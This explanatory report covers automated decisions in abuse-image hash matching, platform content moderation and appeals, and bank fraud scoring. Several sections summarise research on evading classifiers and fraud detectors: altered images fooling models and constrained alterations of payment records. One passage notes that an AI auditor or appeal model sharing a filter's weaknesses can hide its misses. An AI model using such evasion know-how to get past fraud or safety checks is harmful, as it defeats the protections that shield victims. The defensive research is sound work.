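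*Separating fact from fiction* (Sexton, 2026) makes a similar case for the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and lists abuse images. Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, with each layer covering holes in the others. The layers include human review. Sexton also accepts that people wrongly flagged by a system need a robust way to get redress.

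The IWF assesses each image against the legal definition before it creates a hash for matching (IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*). It added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025 (IWF's *All-time hash data*). Microsoft's analysts also review the images behind the hashes they receive. These checks help keep innocent pictures off the list. If one were listed by mistake, everyone who shared it could be flagged. The checks don't prevent false matches when an innocent upload happens to resemble a correctly listed image.

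The best figures on errors in practice come from Google. The European Commission reports that Google's hash matching flagged 1,834 items in 2024 and that reviewers did not confirm 10 of them, or 0.54%. In 2023 they did not confirm 18 of 1,576, or 1.14%. Some of these errors may have come from mistakes in the list rather than from accidental resemblance. Google, at least, did not see the large number of false alarms that had been predicted, which supports the child-protection bodies on their main point.

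Their reply does not settle how accurate the hashes are. Google's system may not be PhotoDNA, and the other companies' data are poor. Microsoft told the Commission that it lacked the data to calculate an error rate. In its own report, it says it reversed its initial decision on 22 items, but not how many matches its reviewers checked. Meta's rate of 0.12% is the share of removed items that it later restored, which leaves out mistakes that nobody challenged. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider Meta's rate consistent with their projections, but their projections are shares of all photos, not of photos already removed.

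The two sides are also discussing different things. The Leuven researchers tested the hash alone, while the child-protection bodies describe a service that includes human reviewers. A hash can be weaker than its makers claim even if the service wrongly accuses very few people. In that case, the service depends on its reviewers, and a government that requires many more services to scan has to make sure there are enough reviewers. Review also intrudes on privacy, because someone at the company has to look at a private picture to find out that it is innocent.

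This matters most for proposals to scan messages on people's phones before encryption. The EU's temporary legal basis for voluntary scanning expired in April 2026, although Google, Meta, Microsoft and others wanted to continue scanning (heise online's *Chat control*). By September, five rounds of negotiations on a permanent law had failed. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom has extended hash matching to more sites, including pornography services (IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*).

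### After a match

A company that finds a match may remove the picture, suspend the account and report the user to NCMEC. Microsoft's reports include the account name, the time and the internet address. NCMEC's staff review each report and try to work out where the incident took place, so that the right police force can investigate. In 2024, NCMEC received about 950,000 reports concerning the EU, counting all methods of detection.

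It is unclear whether a person always checks a matched picture before the company acts. The five companies that reported to the Commission said that trained staff audit hash matches, which could mean that they check only a sample. The Commission mentions systematic review before reporting only for possible new abuse images at Google in 2023. New images are harder to detect because no list contains them, so a recogniser has to judge what they show. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite the case of a father whom Google flagged over photos of his toddler taken for a doctor. Newly taken photos could not have been on any list, so list matching was probably not at fault.

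The order of review, suspension and reporting matters a great deal to someone wrongly flagged. A reviewer who checks the match first may catch the mistake before it affects the user. If the company suspends the account before that review, the user can lose access to email and family photos for as long as an appeal takes. A report to the authorities is even harder to undo, because restoring the account does not withdraw the report. Apple's plan required 30 matches and a human review before any report, which would have protected users better than a system that acts on a single match.

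Even careful review of an image does not always protect an innocent person. Internet Policy Review reports that in 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because hijackers had used innocent people's social media accounts to post abuse material. The automated systems had flagged real abuse images, and a reviewer who saw only the images would have agreed. A prosecutor had to read each case before dropping it, in an office where 13 prosecutors each complete more than a thousand cases a year. Login records could have helped the companies detect the hijackings, for instance by showing a login from an unfamiliar device shortly before the upload.

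## Automated removal on large platforms and the appeals that follow

Hash lists cover only material that somebody has already found. For nudity, hate speech, scams and most other things that platforms ban, a recogniser has to classify new material, and the platform often acts on the result without human review. When a person does check the decision, it is often because the user has appealed.

### Billions of decisions, mostly about products

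The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a platform to tell users why it has restricted their post, product listing or account, and to send a copy of the explanation, without personal details, to a public database. At the start of September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.80 billion decisions by 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. The platforms labelled 43% of them as fully automated. By 21 October, the six-month total on the Commission's *Search “statements of reasons”* page had reached 4.45 billion.

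The large majority of these decisions come from Google Shopping rather than social media, according to *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, in which Maynard describes building a searchable version of the database. Almost all of the Google Shopping decisions removed product listings. TikTok, Facebook, Pinterest, Amazon and AliExpress made most of the remaining decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million decisions by eight large social media platforms in the second half of 2025, about a sixth of the September total for all platforms.

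The 43% therefore says very little about how often software alone removes somebody's photo. Suppose one marketplace makes 70% of all decisions. If it automates 30% of them, the other platforms must automate 73% of theirs to give an overall share of 43%. If it automates 55%, the others automate only 15%. (The marketplace's figures are invented.)

### Two counts of the same decisions

Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million decisions that the same eight social media platforms made between September 2023 and January 2024. More than half came from TikTok. The platforms enforced the vast majority automatically and applied 99% of them across the whole EU or European Economic Area.

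Automated decisions also took effect faster than manual ones. In France, where TikTok relied more on manual detection, the median delay was over 30 days. Platforms probably send the harder cases to people, which may explain some of the delay.

All these figures come from the platforms, and some are hard to believe. X reported to the database that it moderated all content by hand on the day the content was posted, but its transparency reports mentioned automated tools. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram also described extensive automation in their reports but labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. If Meta, which owns both, had labelled all those decisions as fully automated, the Commission's 43% would be up to about six percentage points higher.

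Platforms now publish those reports in a common format, which makes them much easier to compare with the database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports and the database on how many times each platform acted on its own initiative to enforce its own rules in the second half of 2025. The two counts should match.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
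| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The Commission discussed such inconsistencies with the platforms on 2 December 2026, as it reported in *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. The platforms promised to cooperate on publishing the most accurate data possible.

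### The platforms' case for automation

The simplest argument that human moderators could not make every decision is the volume. TikTok made 235 million decisions in the four months that Papaevangelou and Votta studied, and shortly before, it had reported employing 5,827 moderators. To make every decision themselves, each moderator would have had to make about 470 per working day, or roughly one a minute, with no time to check posts that were left up.

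Speed matters because a harmful post does most of its damage while people are seeing and copying it. Automated removal also means moderators, who may spend whole shifts looking at violence and abuse, don't have to see the worst material. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay 52 million dollars to settle a case brought by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

Meta now argues that software can be more accurate too. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it says that large language models detected fake celebrity accounts better in one test than its existing automation and its human reviewers did. It plans to use such models more widely and keep its reviewers for the most sensitive and difficult cases. This division of work is reasonable, but we can infer little from one impersonation test about how well the models would handle hate speech or satire.

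### Copies of the Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. The company's automated recognition systems did not detect it. According to Facebook, the broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it.

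Users then began uploading copies of the video, and Facebook removed about 1.5 million in the first 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of those at upload, so about 300,000 appeared on the site before it took them down. Within days it had found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It blamed this partly on people who worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat its detection, though others had simply filmed a screen or shared a news clip.

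The filter therefore stopped about 80% of the copies that Facebook knew of. Nobody can count the copies Facebook never found. A heavily edited version can get past perceptual hashing until somebody finds it and adds it to the list. There were 800 versions, so people had to find and add many of them.

Facebook began matching the soundtrack as well as the picture, to help it identify copies that looked different. In May 2019 it introduced a rule that suspended people from live broadcasting after a single serious violation, and it put 7.5 million dollars into university research on detecting manipulated media. It also sought footage from police firearms training, because its recognisers had been trained on too few real attacks filmed from the gunman's viewpoint. Facebook feared that more sensitive recognisers would flag thousands of video game streams and that its reviewers would miss a real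 attack among them.

### Eight image classifiers compared

Platforms rarely let outsiders test their filters, so researchers test classifiers they can obtain. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 images, some from the web and some made by AI, and labelled each safe or unsafe. The unsafe images fell into 11 categories. They then tested five conventional image classifiers and three general-purpose models that can process both images and text.

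They scored each classifier on precision P, the share of flagged images that really were unsafe, and recall R, the share of unsafe images that it flagged. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

A classifier with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 0.64. The table compares the best general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, with Q16, the conventional classifier that covered the most categories.

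| Category | GPT-4V | Q16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.85 | Not covered |
| Shocking | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Violence | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Self-harm | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Hate | 0.42 | 0.53 |

Q16 missed 31% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of safe ones. GPT-4V missed 14% but wrongly flagged 43% of the safe images. A platform could hardly use either model without human review. However, the test was harder than ordinary moderation because the researchers had found the images by searching for terms connected with unsafe content, so even the safe ones were often borderline.

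Qu and colleagues also altered images on purpose. The general-purpose models were harder to fool this way than the conventional classifiers, but an attacker with full access to the models could still fool them. Most of the classifiers were easier to fool with AI-generated images than with real ones.

GPT-4V dates from 2023, and current models would very probably score higher. It was also slow and expensive. Classifying 1,000 images took 50 minutes and cost about $20, so a million would cost about $20,000.

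### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

In the first two years of the DSA, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026)). This rate can't be applied to all moderation decisions, because users choose which ones to appeal, and people who have done nothing wrong are presumably more likely to do so.

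Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, w the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, and c the share of correctly treated users who appeal. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, the reversal rate is

ew ÷ [ew + (1 − e)c].

Suppose a platform makes 1,000 removals and 100 of them are wrong. If users appeal 30% of the wrong removals and 5% of the correct ones, the platform receives 30 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. If it reverses only the justified ones, its reversal rate is 40%, although only 10% of its removals were wrong. The reversal rate equals the error rate only if users appeal wrong and correct removals equally often.

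In the third quarter of 2025, Meta estimated that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, which puts its error rate at about 10%. This is compatible with the Commission's 30% reversal rate, although the two figures cover different companies and periods. An error rate of 10% would produce a 30% reversal rate if users whose content was wrongly removed appealed about four times as often as other users whose content was removed.

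Meta prefers to say that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That is also accurate, but Meta counts hundreds of billions of posts and other items each quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. Errors can also come in bursts. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals late in 2025.

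Reversal rates are even higher for appeals decided outside the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under the DSA, hears disputes about six social media services. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026.

| What the user challenged | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
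| Refusal to remove a post | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Only the most determined users get this far, so these rates are even less representative of ordinary decisions. They also exclude the 72% of the centre's decisions in which it found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Counting those as reversals on the merits would give a rate of 88%.

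### Nobody appeals a missed post

When a platform wrongly removes a post, its owner can complain, but when a platform misses a post, there is no decision to challenge until somebody reports it. Under the DSA, the person who reports a post can challenge the platform's refusal to remove it, which accounts for the second row of the table. Organised groups do much of this reporting and challenging. Three civil society organisations that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, and it sided with them in 68%. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its cases, mostly about hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or never assessed. Because digiQ chose the posts, the 84% doesn't measure how much Slovak hate speech platforms miss. A language without such a group could have just as many missed posts but no disputes.

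Platforms must also report how accurate their automated systems are, and recall is the figure that reflects missed posts. Trujillo and colleagues list what the companies reported for the second half of 2025:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

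Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems miss almost half of what they should catch, because violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts broke the rules, and a recogniser removed 52 of them and two posts that didn't. It would have missed 48 violations and wrongly removed two posts, so it would be right 99.95% of the time.

Taken literally, YouTube's recall figure would mean that its systems miss nearly everything. The companies probably define recall differently, in which case TikTok's 94% may not be comparable with Facebook's 52% either.

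A platform has to audit what it left up to estimate what it has missed. Meta has reviewers label a sample and estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content fell from about 0.20% to 0.15% late in 2025. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity rose from about 0.07% to 0.10%, but Meta attributes this to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which affected how they labelled the sample.

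A human audit should catch many altered images, because people can usually still see what the images show. But Meta is starting to use AI to measure prevalence as well. Since an image altered to fool one model often fools another, an AI auditor might miss the same images that the filter missed, and the measured prevalence would be too low. Meta has not published enough about the method to tell whether this is a problem, but it could find out cheaply by having people label part of the sample.

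### When software also hears the appeal

The same difficulty arises if software decides appeals. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to more AI. Meta also planned to send more of its human review work to language models by the end of the year, according to *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (MediaPost, 2026). In November, Meta employees complained of wrongful deletions by its AI moderation, according to *Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor* (Dobler, 2026). None of these reports establishes how common the mistakes are. EU law gives users some right to human involvement in a complaint.

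A second model can correct a first one's mistakes, especially if it is more capable or sees more context, such as the rest of a conversation. But if it shares the first model's weaknesses, it will tend to confirm those mistakes. The reversal rate would then fall, as it would if the platform had removed fewer innocent posts, and an outsider could not tell which had happened. Having people decide a random sample of the same appeals would distinguish the two causes.

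An outside appeals body can review only the content that the platform gives it. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. In some cases, platforms said they could not find the post that led to the suspension. The centre's decisions are also not binding. It knows of only a few cases in which platforms acted on its decisions for the three hate speech groups, so most of the posts it found to break the rules are still online.

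## Fraud scores that approve or block payments

A bank that wrongly approves a payment often cannot get the money back, whereas a platform can still delete a post it wrongly left online. Yet people review hardly any payment approvals, because software makes them in moments and there are far too many to check.

### From payment to decision

When somebody pays, a fraud model receives the amount, the time, the card or account, the recipient and some details of the device. Software adds figures computed from past behaviour, such as how many payments were made with the card in the last 24 hours. The model turns all this into a score, which the system uses to approve the payment, block it or queue it for an analyst.

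Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, but fraudulent payments are so rare that reviewing every transaction by hand would cost too much, as Zeng, Bi and colleagues note in *FraudBench* (2026). An online shop can investigate an order before shipping it, but an instant bank transfer in the EU must arrive within ten seconds, so the bank's software has to decide alone.

Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that Amazon, their employer, uses to choose which orders to pass and which to send to human investigators. It compares the expected profit from each choice. Let s be the probability that an order is fraudulent, v its price, m the profit margin, d the share of the price that the company loses on a fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. Passing the order earns, on average,

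vm(1 − s) − vds,

while investigating it costs c + f(1 − s). (The rule counts no profit from an order under investigation.) Passing is therefore the better choice if

s < (vm + c + f) ÷ [v(m + d) + f].

Suppose a hypothetical shop has a 10% margin, loses the other 90% of the price on a fraudulent order, spends $5 on each investigation and loses $20 when it annoys an honest customer. Its system should pass a $50 order unless the probability of fraud exceeds 43%, but it should investigate a $500 order if that probability exceeds 14%. A shop that follows this rule knowingly lets some small frauds through because catching them would cost more than the frauds themselves.

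Butler and colleagues observe that fraudsters probe a fraud-scoring system for gaps, and that their orders then cluster just below its threshold for investigation. FraudFox gives confirmed frauds near the threshold more weight when it updates, which moves the threshold towards them. The paper reports a visible fall in losses after Amazon introduced FraudFox.

A fraudster who lowers a payment's score by asking for less money also steals less, and so has a reason to stay close to the threshold. Someone who alters a banned image has no such reason, because they lose nothing by pushing its score far below the threshold. Sending a few more borderline cases to analysts should therefore catch more altered payments than altered images, at least until the fraudsters adjust.

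### Why a wrong approval matters most

The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank counted €4.2 billion of payment fraud in 2024 across the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries), up from €3.5 billion in 2023. Fraud made up about €2 of every €100,000 paid.

Financial institutions estimate that they recover less than 25% of their fraud losses, according to a figure cited in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, Politecnico di Milano, 2023). *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that it is often too late to stop a scam after the customer has sent the money.

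The bank that approves a payment may not bear the loss. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers across the EEA in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). This is mainly because scammers often persuade customers to send the money themselves, and banks tend to treat such payments as the customer's decision.

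People usually notice when money has left their account, whereas they rarely complain when a content filter misses a banned image. Banks therefore learn about many of the frauds they approved and can train their models on them. They learn much less about their false alarms, since a blocked payment leaves no victim to confirm that it was fraudulent.

The main second signal in Europe is strong customer authentication, which requires payers to prove who they are in two ways, for example with a password and a phone. It seems to work well for cards. Banque de France's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* notes that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where authentication is not required and sellers often skip it. Part of that gap may reflect other differences between foreign and domestic purchases. The effect on bank transfers was less clear. Authentication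 also cannot stop a scam in which the real customer confirms the payment, which leaves the fraud score as one of the few remaining checks.

### What a payer can change

An attacker can change any pixel in a digital picture by a small amount, but has much less freedom to alter a payment record. The amount has to be positive, a card cannot be partly Visa and partly Mastercard, and the payer cannot edit the bank's own records. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), one of whom works for the payment company Worldline, add in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that the model judges a payment partly by the account's past behavior.

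Suppose a customer usually spends about €40 at a time, and a thief tries to send €400 from their account. The model receives the amount, but it may also receive the ratio to the customer's average, which is 10, and the total for the day. If the thief cuts the payment to €200, all three figures change together, so the thief cannot choose them separately. The thief also cannot change the customer's average over the past month, because it was set by earlier payments.

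Methods developed for images ignore the links between figures in payment data, so they may produce a combination that no real series of payments could have caused, as Carminati, Santini and colleagues explained in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020). Their method worked with real payments, and between 60% and 100% of the altered transactions evaded the detectors in tests on two bank datasets that held only legitimate transactions. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that robustness researchers have historically paid less attention to models for such records than to models for images.

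Zeng and colleagues measured how much the restrictions matter. They altered records from public datasets and counted how many changed a neural network's decision while remaining valid financial records. In the first version of the test, the software could change anything, and the researchers discarded invalid records afterwards. In the second, it had to follow the main validity rules from the start. In the third, it had to follow those rules and could change only the fields that an outsider controls. The counts are averages over three runs.

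| Data | Any change, invalid records discarded | Validity rules built in | Rules built in, outsider's fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |

A bank that ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that it faced almost no risk, because the software had produced impossible records. A fraudster who knows what a payment looks like would avoid such records.

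For online payments, limiting the attacker to fields that a payer could realistically change removed 95% of the successes, because the model relied mostly on other information. The loan model, which predicts who will fail to repay, lacked this protection because it relied heavily on facts that borrowers control, such as the income they report and the size of the loan they request. The limit even raised the number of successes against the loan model. About 2,830 decisions changed in both the second and third tests, but in the third all the altered records were valid.

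A bank can make its model harder to fool by favoring figures from its own records over figures the customer types in. This helps less with new customers, who have no history yet.

### Feedzai's training with altered payments

The most detailed defensive study comes from Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software. Six of the seven researchers worked there, so they had a commercial interest in showing that the defence works. They also had data that academics can rarely get.

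Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, used a payment network's records for every card with at least one fraud and 5% of the cards with none, about 180 million transactions in total. They kept the 34 million made online, where fraud is more common, and 1.2% of these were fraudulent. They trained the model on the first ten weeks of data, adjusted it on the next four and tested it on the last six, so in testing it scored payments made later than any it had learned from, as it would in use.

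In the study, an attacker can directly change a payment's raw fields, such as the amount and the time. The model also receives engineered features, which software computes from the raw fields and from earlier payments. Experts had designed about 250 of these features for a real fraud system.

The researchers altered only raw fields and then calculated how each change would affect the engineered features. If a cardholder has spent €1,200 in the last hour, including the current payment of €100, halving that payment lowers the hourly total to €1,150. Other features depend on which earlier payments fall within a time window. Recomputing those for every alteration would have taken too long, so the researchers trained additional models to estimate them and discarded the features these models estimated poorly.

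The researchers also replaced the usual distance limit on alterations, because a distance between two payments means little to a thief. They interviewed fraud experts, assigned a penalty to each type of change, and limited the total penalty. Lowering the payment amount reduces the thief's profit, for example, so large reductions received high penalties.

The training works like adversarial training for images, except that the software alters only known frauds, uses only changes that a thief could afford, and keeps the fraud label on the altered versions. The model was a large set of decision trees, which many fraud systems use and which usually outperforms neural networks on such records.

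The ordinary model initially caught 58% of frauds when Melo and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of honest payments. Even that rate can produce many false alarms. Among a million payments of which 1,000 are fraudulent (an invented but plausible number), such a model would flag 580 frauds and 9,990 honest payments, or about 17 false alarms for every fraud caught. Melo and colleagues therefore scored their models on the average share of frauds caught across false alarm rates from zero to 1%.

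On that measure, moderate alterations reduced the ordinary model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones left it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented losses this large. But models trained this way did 4% to 7% worse on unaltered payments, with the largest drop coming from training on the most aggressive alterations.

Whether a bank should accept this trade depends on how many frauds are altered in such ways. Let q be that share, c the performance lost without attack and L the performance that the ordinary model loses on altered frauds. If the trained model does equally well on altered and unaltered frauds, it comes out ahead when

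q > c ÷ L.

With L at 30%, the break-even share is about 13% if training causes a 4% loss and about 23% if it causes a 7% loss. These figures assume that the trained model does as well on altered frauds as on ordinary ones, which is the best it can do, so the true break-even share is higher. Against the most aggressive alterations, L is close to 100%, so a much smaller share would justify the training.

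There is some doubt about how well the protection would last, because the study tested the model on the same general kinds of alterations it was trained on. Lunghi and colleagues point out that training against one kind typically gives no guarantee against another. Melo and colleagues themselves suggest training a model on data from before a known change in fraudsters' behaviour and testing it on data from afterwards. That would be a more convincing test, because real fraudsters would have chosen the alterations.

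### The Milan group's artificial frauds

Feedzai's method starts from known frauds, while the method of Paladini and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2020 study, starts from legitimate payments, so a bank can use it without waiting for a real attack. The bank takes random legitimate payments from its records and modifies them to resemble frauds that imitate the customer. It runs these artificial frauds through its model, adds the ones the model misses to the training data, labelled as fraud, and retrains the model.

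The group tested the defence against a simulated fraudster who also corrupts the model over time. This can happen when a bank retrains its model on approved payments, because the model then learns from every missed fraud as if it were an honest payment. Without the defence, attackers with limited knowledge of the system stole an average of between €41,995 and €388,342, depending on the setting.

| What the attacker knew | Reduction in the amount stolen |
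|---|---|
| Little or part of the system | 32% to 96%, and in some cases 100% |
| Everything, including the defence | 18% to 84% |

The defence usually remained partly effective even when the attacker knew about it. The exception was a system based on active learning, in which a model selects cases for people to label. This system improved less than the others and sometimes got worse.

The added protection also raised false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. A bank with 1,000 false alarms a day would then have about 1,130 to 1,830. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, the increase would add about 11 to 69 hours of work a day. A bank that cannot hire the analysts would have to raise its threshold and lose some of the protection it had gained.

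Researchers disagree about how realistic this slow corruption of a model is. Lunghi and colleagues think that even many fraudsters working together could hardly insert enough payments to influence a model that learns from the huge volume of payments in a real system. Paladini and colleagues argue that the attacker only needs to change how the model treats a few chosen victims. Their argument is plausible if the model relies heavily on each customer's own history, but less so if it learns mainly from patterns across all customers.

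### Defences and gaps since 2025

In 2026, Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison of defences on public data. They scored a neural network from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. The attacks could change only the fields that an outsider controls.

| Data | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 |
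| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 |
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets. It helped most on the loan data, where attacks could most reduce the undefended model's performance. The gain on online payments is small and may be partly due to chance. A defence that needs less computation, trimming unusually large or small values before they reach the model, did not help on the loan data and made the other two results worse. Altered payments are meant to look ordinary, so trimming extreme values would not be expected to help.

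These results support Feedzai's with different data and a different type of model. Both studies share a weakness, because the researchers tested their models against the same attack method used in training. Zeng and colleagues also treated each record as a separate item and did not limit the attacker by cost, which they say could be improved.

*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PaySeqGen, a system tested at the payment company Ant International. It infers fraudsters' goals from sequences of real fraudulent payments, including how fraudsters reacted when the company refused one, and generates new sequences to train the detector. In experiments it did better than other ways of generating training data, and a test in the company's live system confirmed the benefit. The method also points analysts to the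 suspicious part of a long payment history, which should shorten each review.

Fraud is harder to detect when it targets the AI agents that some people now use to buy things. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) tested detectors on 20 classes of this fraud, based on real traffic. The detectors did no better than chance on eight classes, and did worst on the economic ones.

If a dishonest seller slowly raises the price it charges one agent, the agent's own past payments make the new price look normal. The benchmark paper's suggested remedy also uses a second signal, the price the seller advertises to everyone else. That price is a better reference because the seller cannot change it without changing it for every buyer.

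*Agentic Commerce Bench* also rules out human review of each payment because it costs too much. In an invented example, a review costs $5 and an agent spends $2 at a time, so checking a single payment would lose money even if it were certainly fraudulent. Checking the agent's last 500 payments together for $50 would save money if more than 5% of the $1,000 spent were fraudulent and the company could recover that money. But many of those payments would already have gone through, so this would be an audit rather than a review before payment.

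### How far the laboratory resembles a bank

The evasion rate of 60% to 100% comes from artificial frauds. The bank had removed all known fraud from its data, which covered parts of 2012 to 2015, and Carminati and colleagues worked with experts to create frauds amounting to about 1% of transactions. They trained the detectors on some of these frauds and tested them on others. This test can't establish how well the detectors would have caught real fraud at the time, let alone in 2026. Feedzai's study is stronger here because the researchers altered real frauds.

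The studies also assume a well-informed attacker. Carminati and colleagues gave the attacker at least a month of the victim's payment history, and Melo and colleagues gave their attack software the exact score of every attempt. A real thief normally learns only whether a payment went through, and the bank may block the card after a few refusals. In the 2020 study, however, knowing more about the detector did not significantly raise the success rate unless the attacker knew everything about it.

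Evasion in real payment data looks cruder than in the laboratory. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), a paper on a model for Ant International's payment service Antom, examined 2,880 payment histories that people had labelled. A cluster of 374 consisted mostly of attempts to get past risk controls, typically by trying again at the same shop soon after a refusal. The median gap between attempts was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours in histories outside the cluster. A system that looks at the sequence of payments can detect repeated attempts even if each payment looks harmless. The cluster contains only what people had recognised and labelled, so subtler evasion may be missing.

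Other controls can also prevent a loss when a model is fooled. In August 2025 PayPal's filter for fraudulent direct debits reportedly failed, and German banks halted payments from the company after noticing millions of suspicious debits, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. The Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that the sum might exceed €10 billion, as heise online's *Paypal* also notes, while a banking source told Reuters that it was between hundreds of millions and billions. PayPal described the incident as a temporary service interruption. Nobody had altered an input, but the case shows that a second institution can catch what the first one lets through. Stopping payments on such a large scale must also have delayed many honest ones.

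Fraud attempts therefore probably end in theft less often than attacks succeed in the laboratory, though fraudsters with many stolen cards need only some attempts to succeed.

### The face check in Shanghai

Some services add face recognition as a second signal to confirm who is behind an account or a transaction, but it can fail too. Prosecutors in Shanghai reported that a criminal group operating since 2018 had got past the face check of a government-run identity system, and that its shell company then issued fake tax invoices valued at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, which The Star also carried (2021). The authorities prosecuted two people.

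The system did not check whether the pictures came from a live camera. The recogniser may well have matched the faces correctly, in which case a more accurate one would not have helped.

MITRE (2023), an American non-profit research organisation, reports a loss of more than $77 million in what appears to be the same case. That probably overstates the damage, because the prosecutors' figure is the value written on the invoices, and the tax the state lost would be only part of it.

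A less certain case is that of a bank customer in Beijing, named only as Li. A caller posing as a police officer persuaded her to move her money to a new account. She said that 430,000 yuan, about $60,000, left her account within minutes in June 2021, although the bank was supposed to verify the transfer by face recognition (Caixin Global, *The heated fight against facial recognition scams*, 2022). Caixin's report does not establish how the transfer passed the face check.

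### Customers wrongly blocked

A wrongly declined card payment is usually a small problem, because the customer can confirm the purchase with the bank or pay another way. A frozen account is far more serious, especially for someone who needs it to pay rent or run a shop.

In September 2025, banks in Thailand blocked transactions for many people before anyone had heard their side. Banks there must suspend transactions linked to suspected mule accounts, which scammers use to move stolen money. The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* describes how the suspensions follow the trail of the money under a royal decree, so they were not errors by a fraud model.

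Banks and the authorities were flagging about 10,000 accounts a week that month, according to Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact on innocent merchants*. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reported that thousands of innocent people were affected. Small retailers complained of little or no warning and no right of redress, according to Thai PBS World's *Central bank seeks fix to wrongful freezing of accounts*.

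The central bank and the commercial banks then changed the procedure, promising to release innocent customers' money within four hours to one working day instead of three to seven days. They would hold only the sum linked to the fraud and notify the customer by text message or in the banking app (The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025)). They were also developing a system to release innocent accounts without waiting for a complaint.

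Holding only the disputed sum is probably the most useful of these changes, because it limits the harm of a false alarm even when the review is slow. It would work equally well for accounts that a fraud model has flagged.

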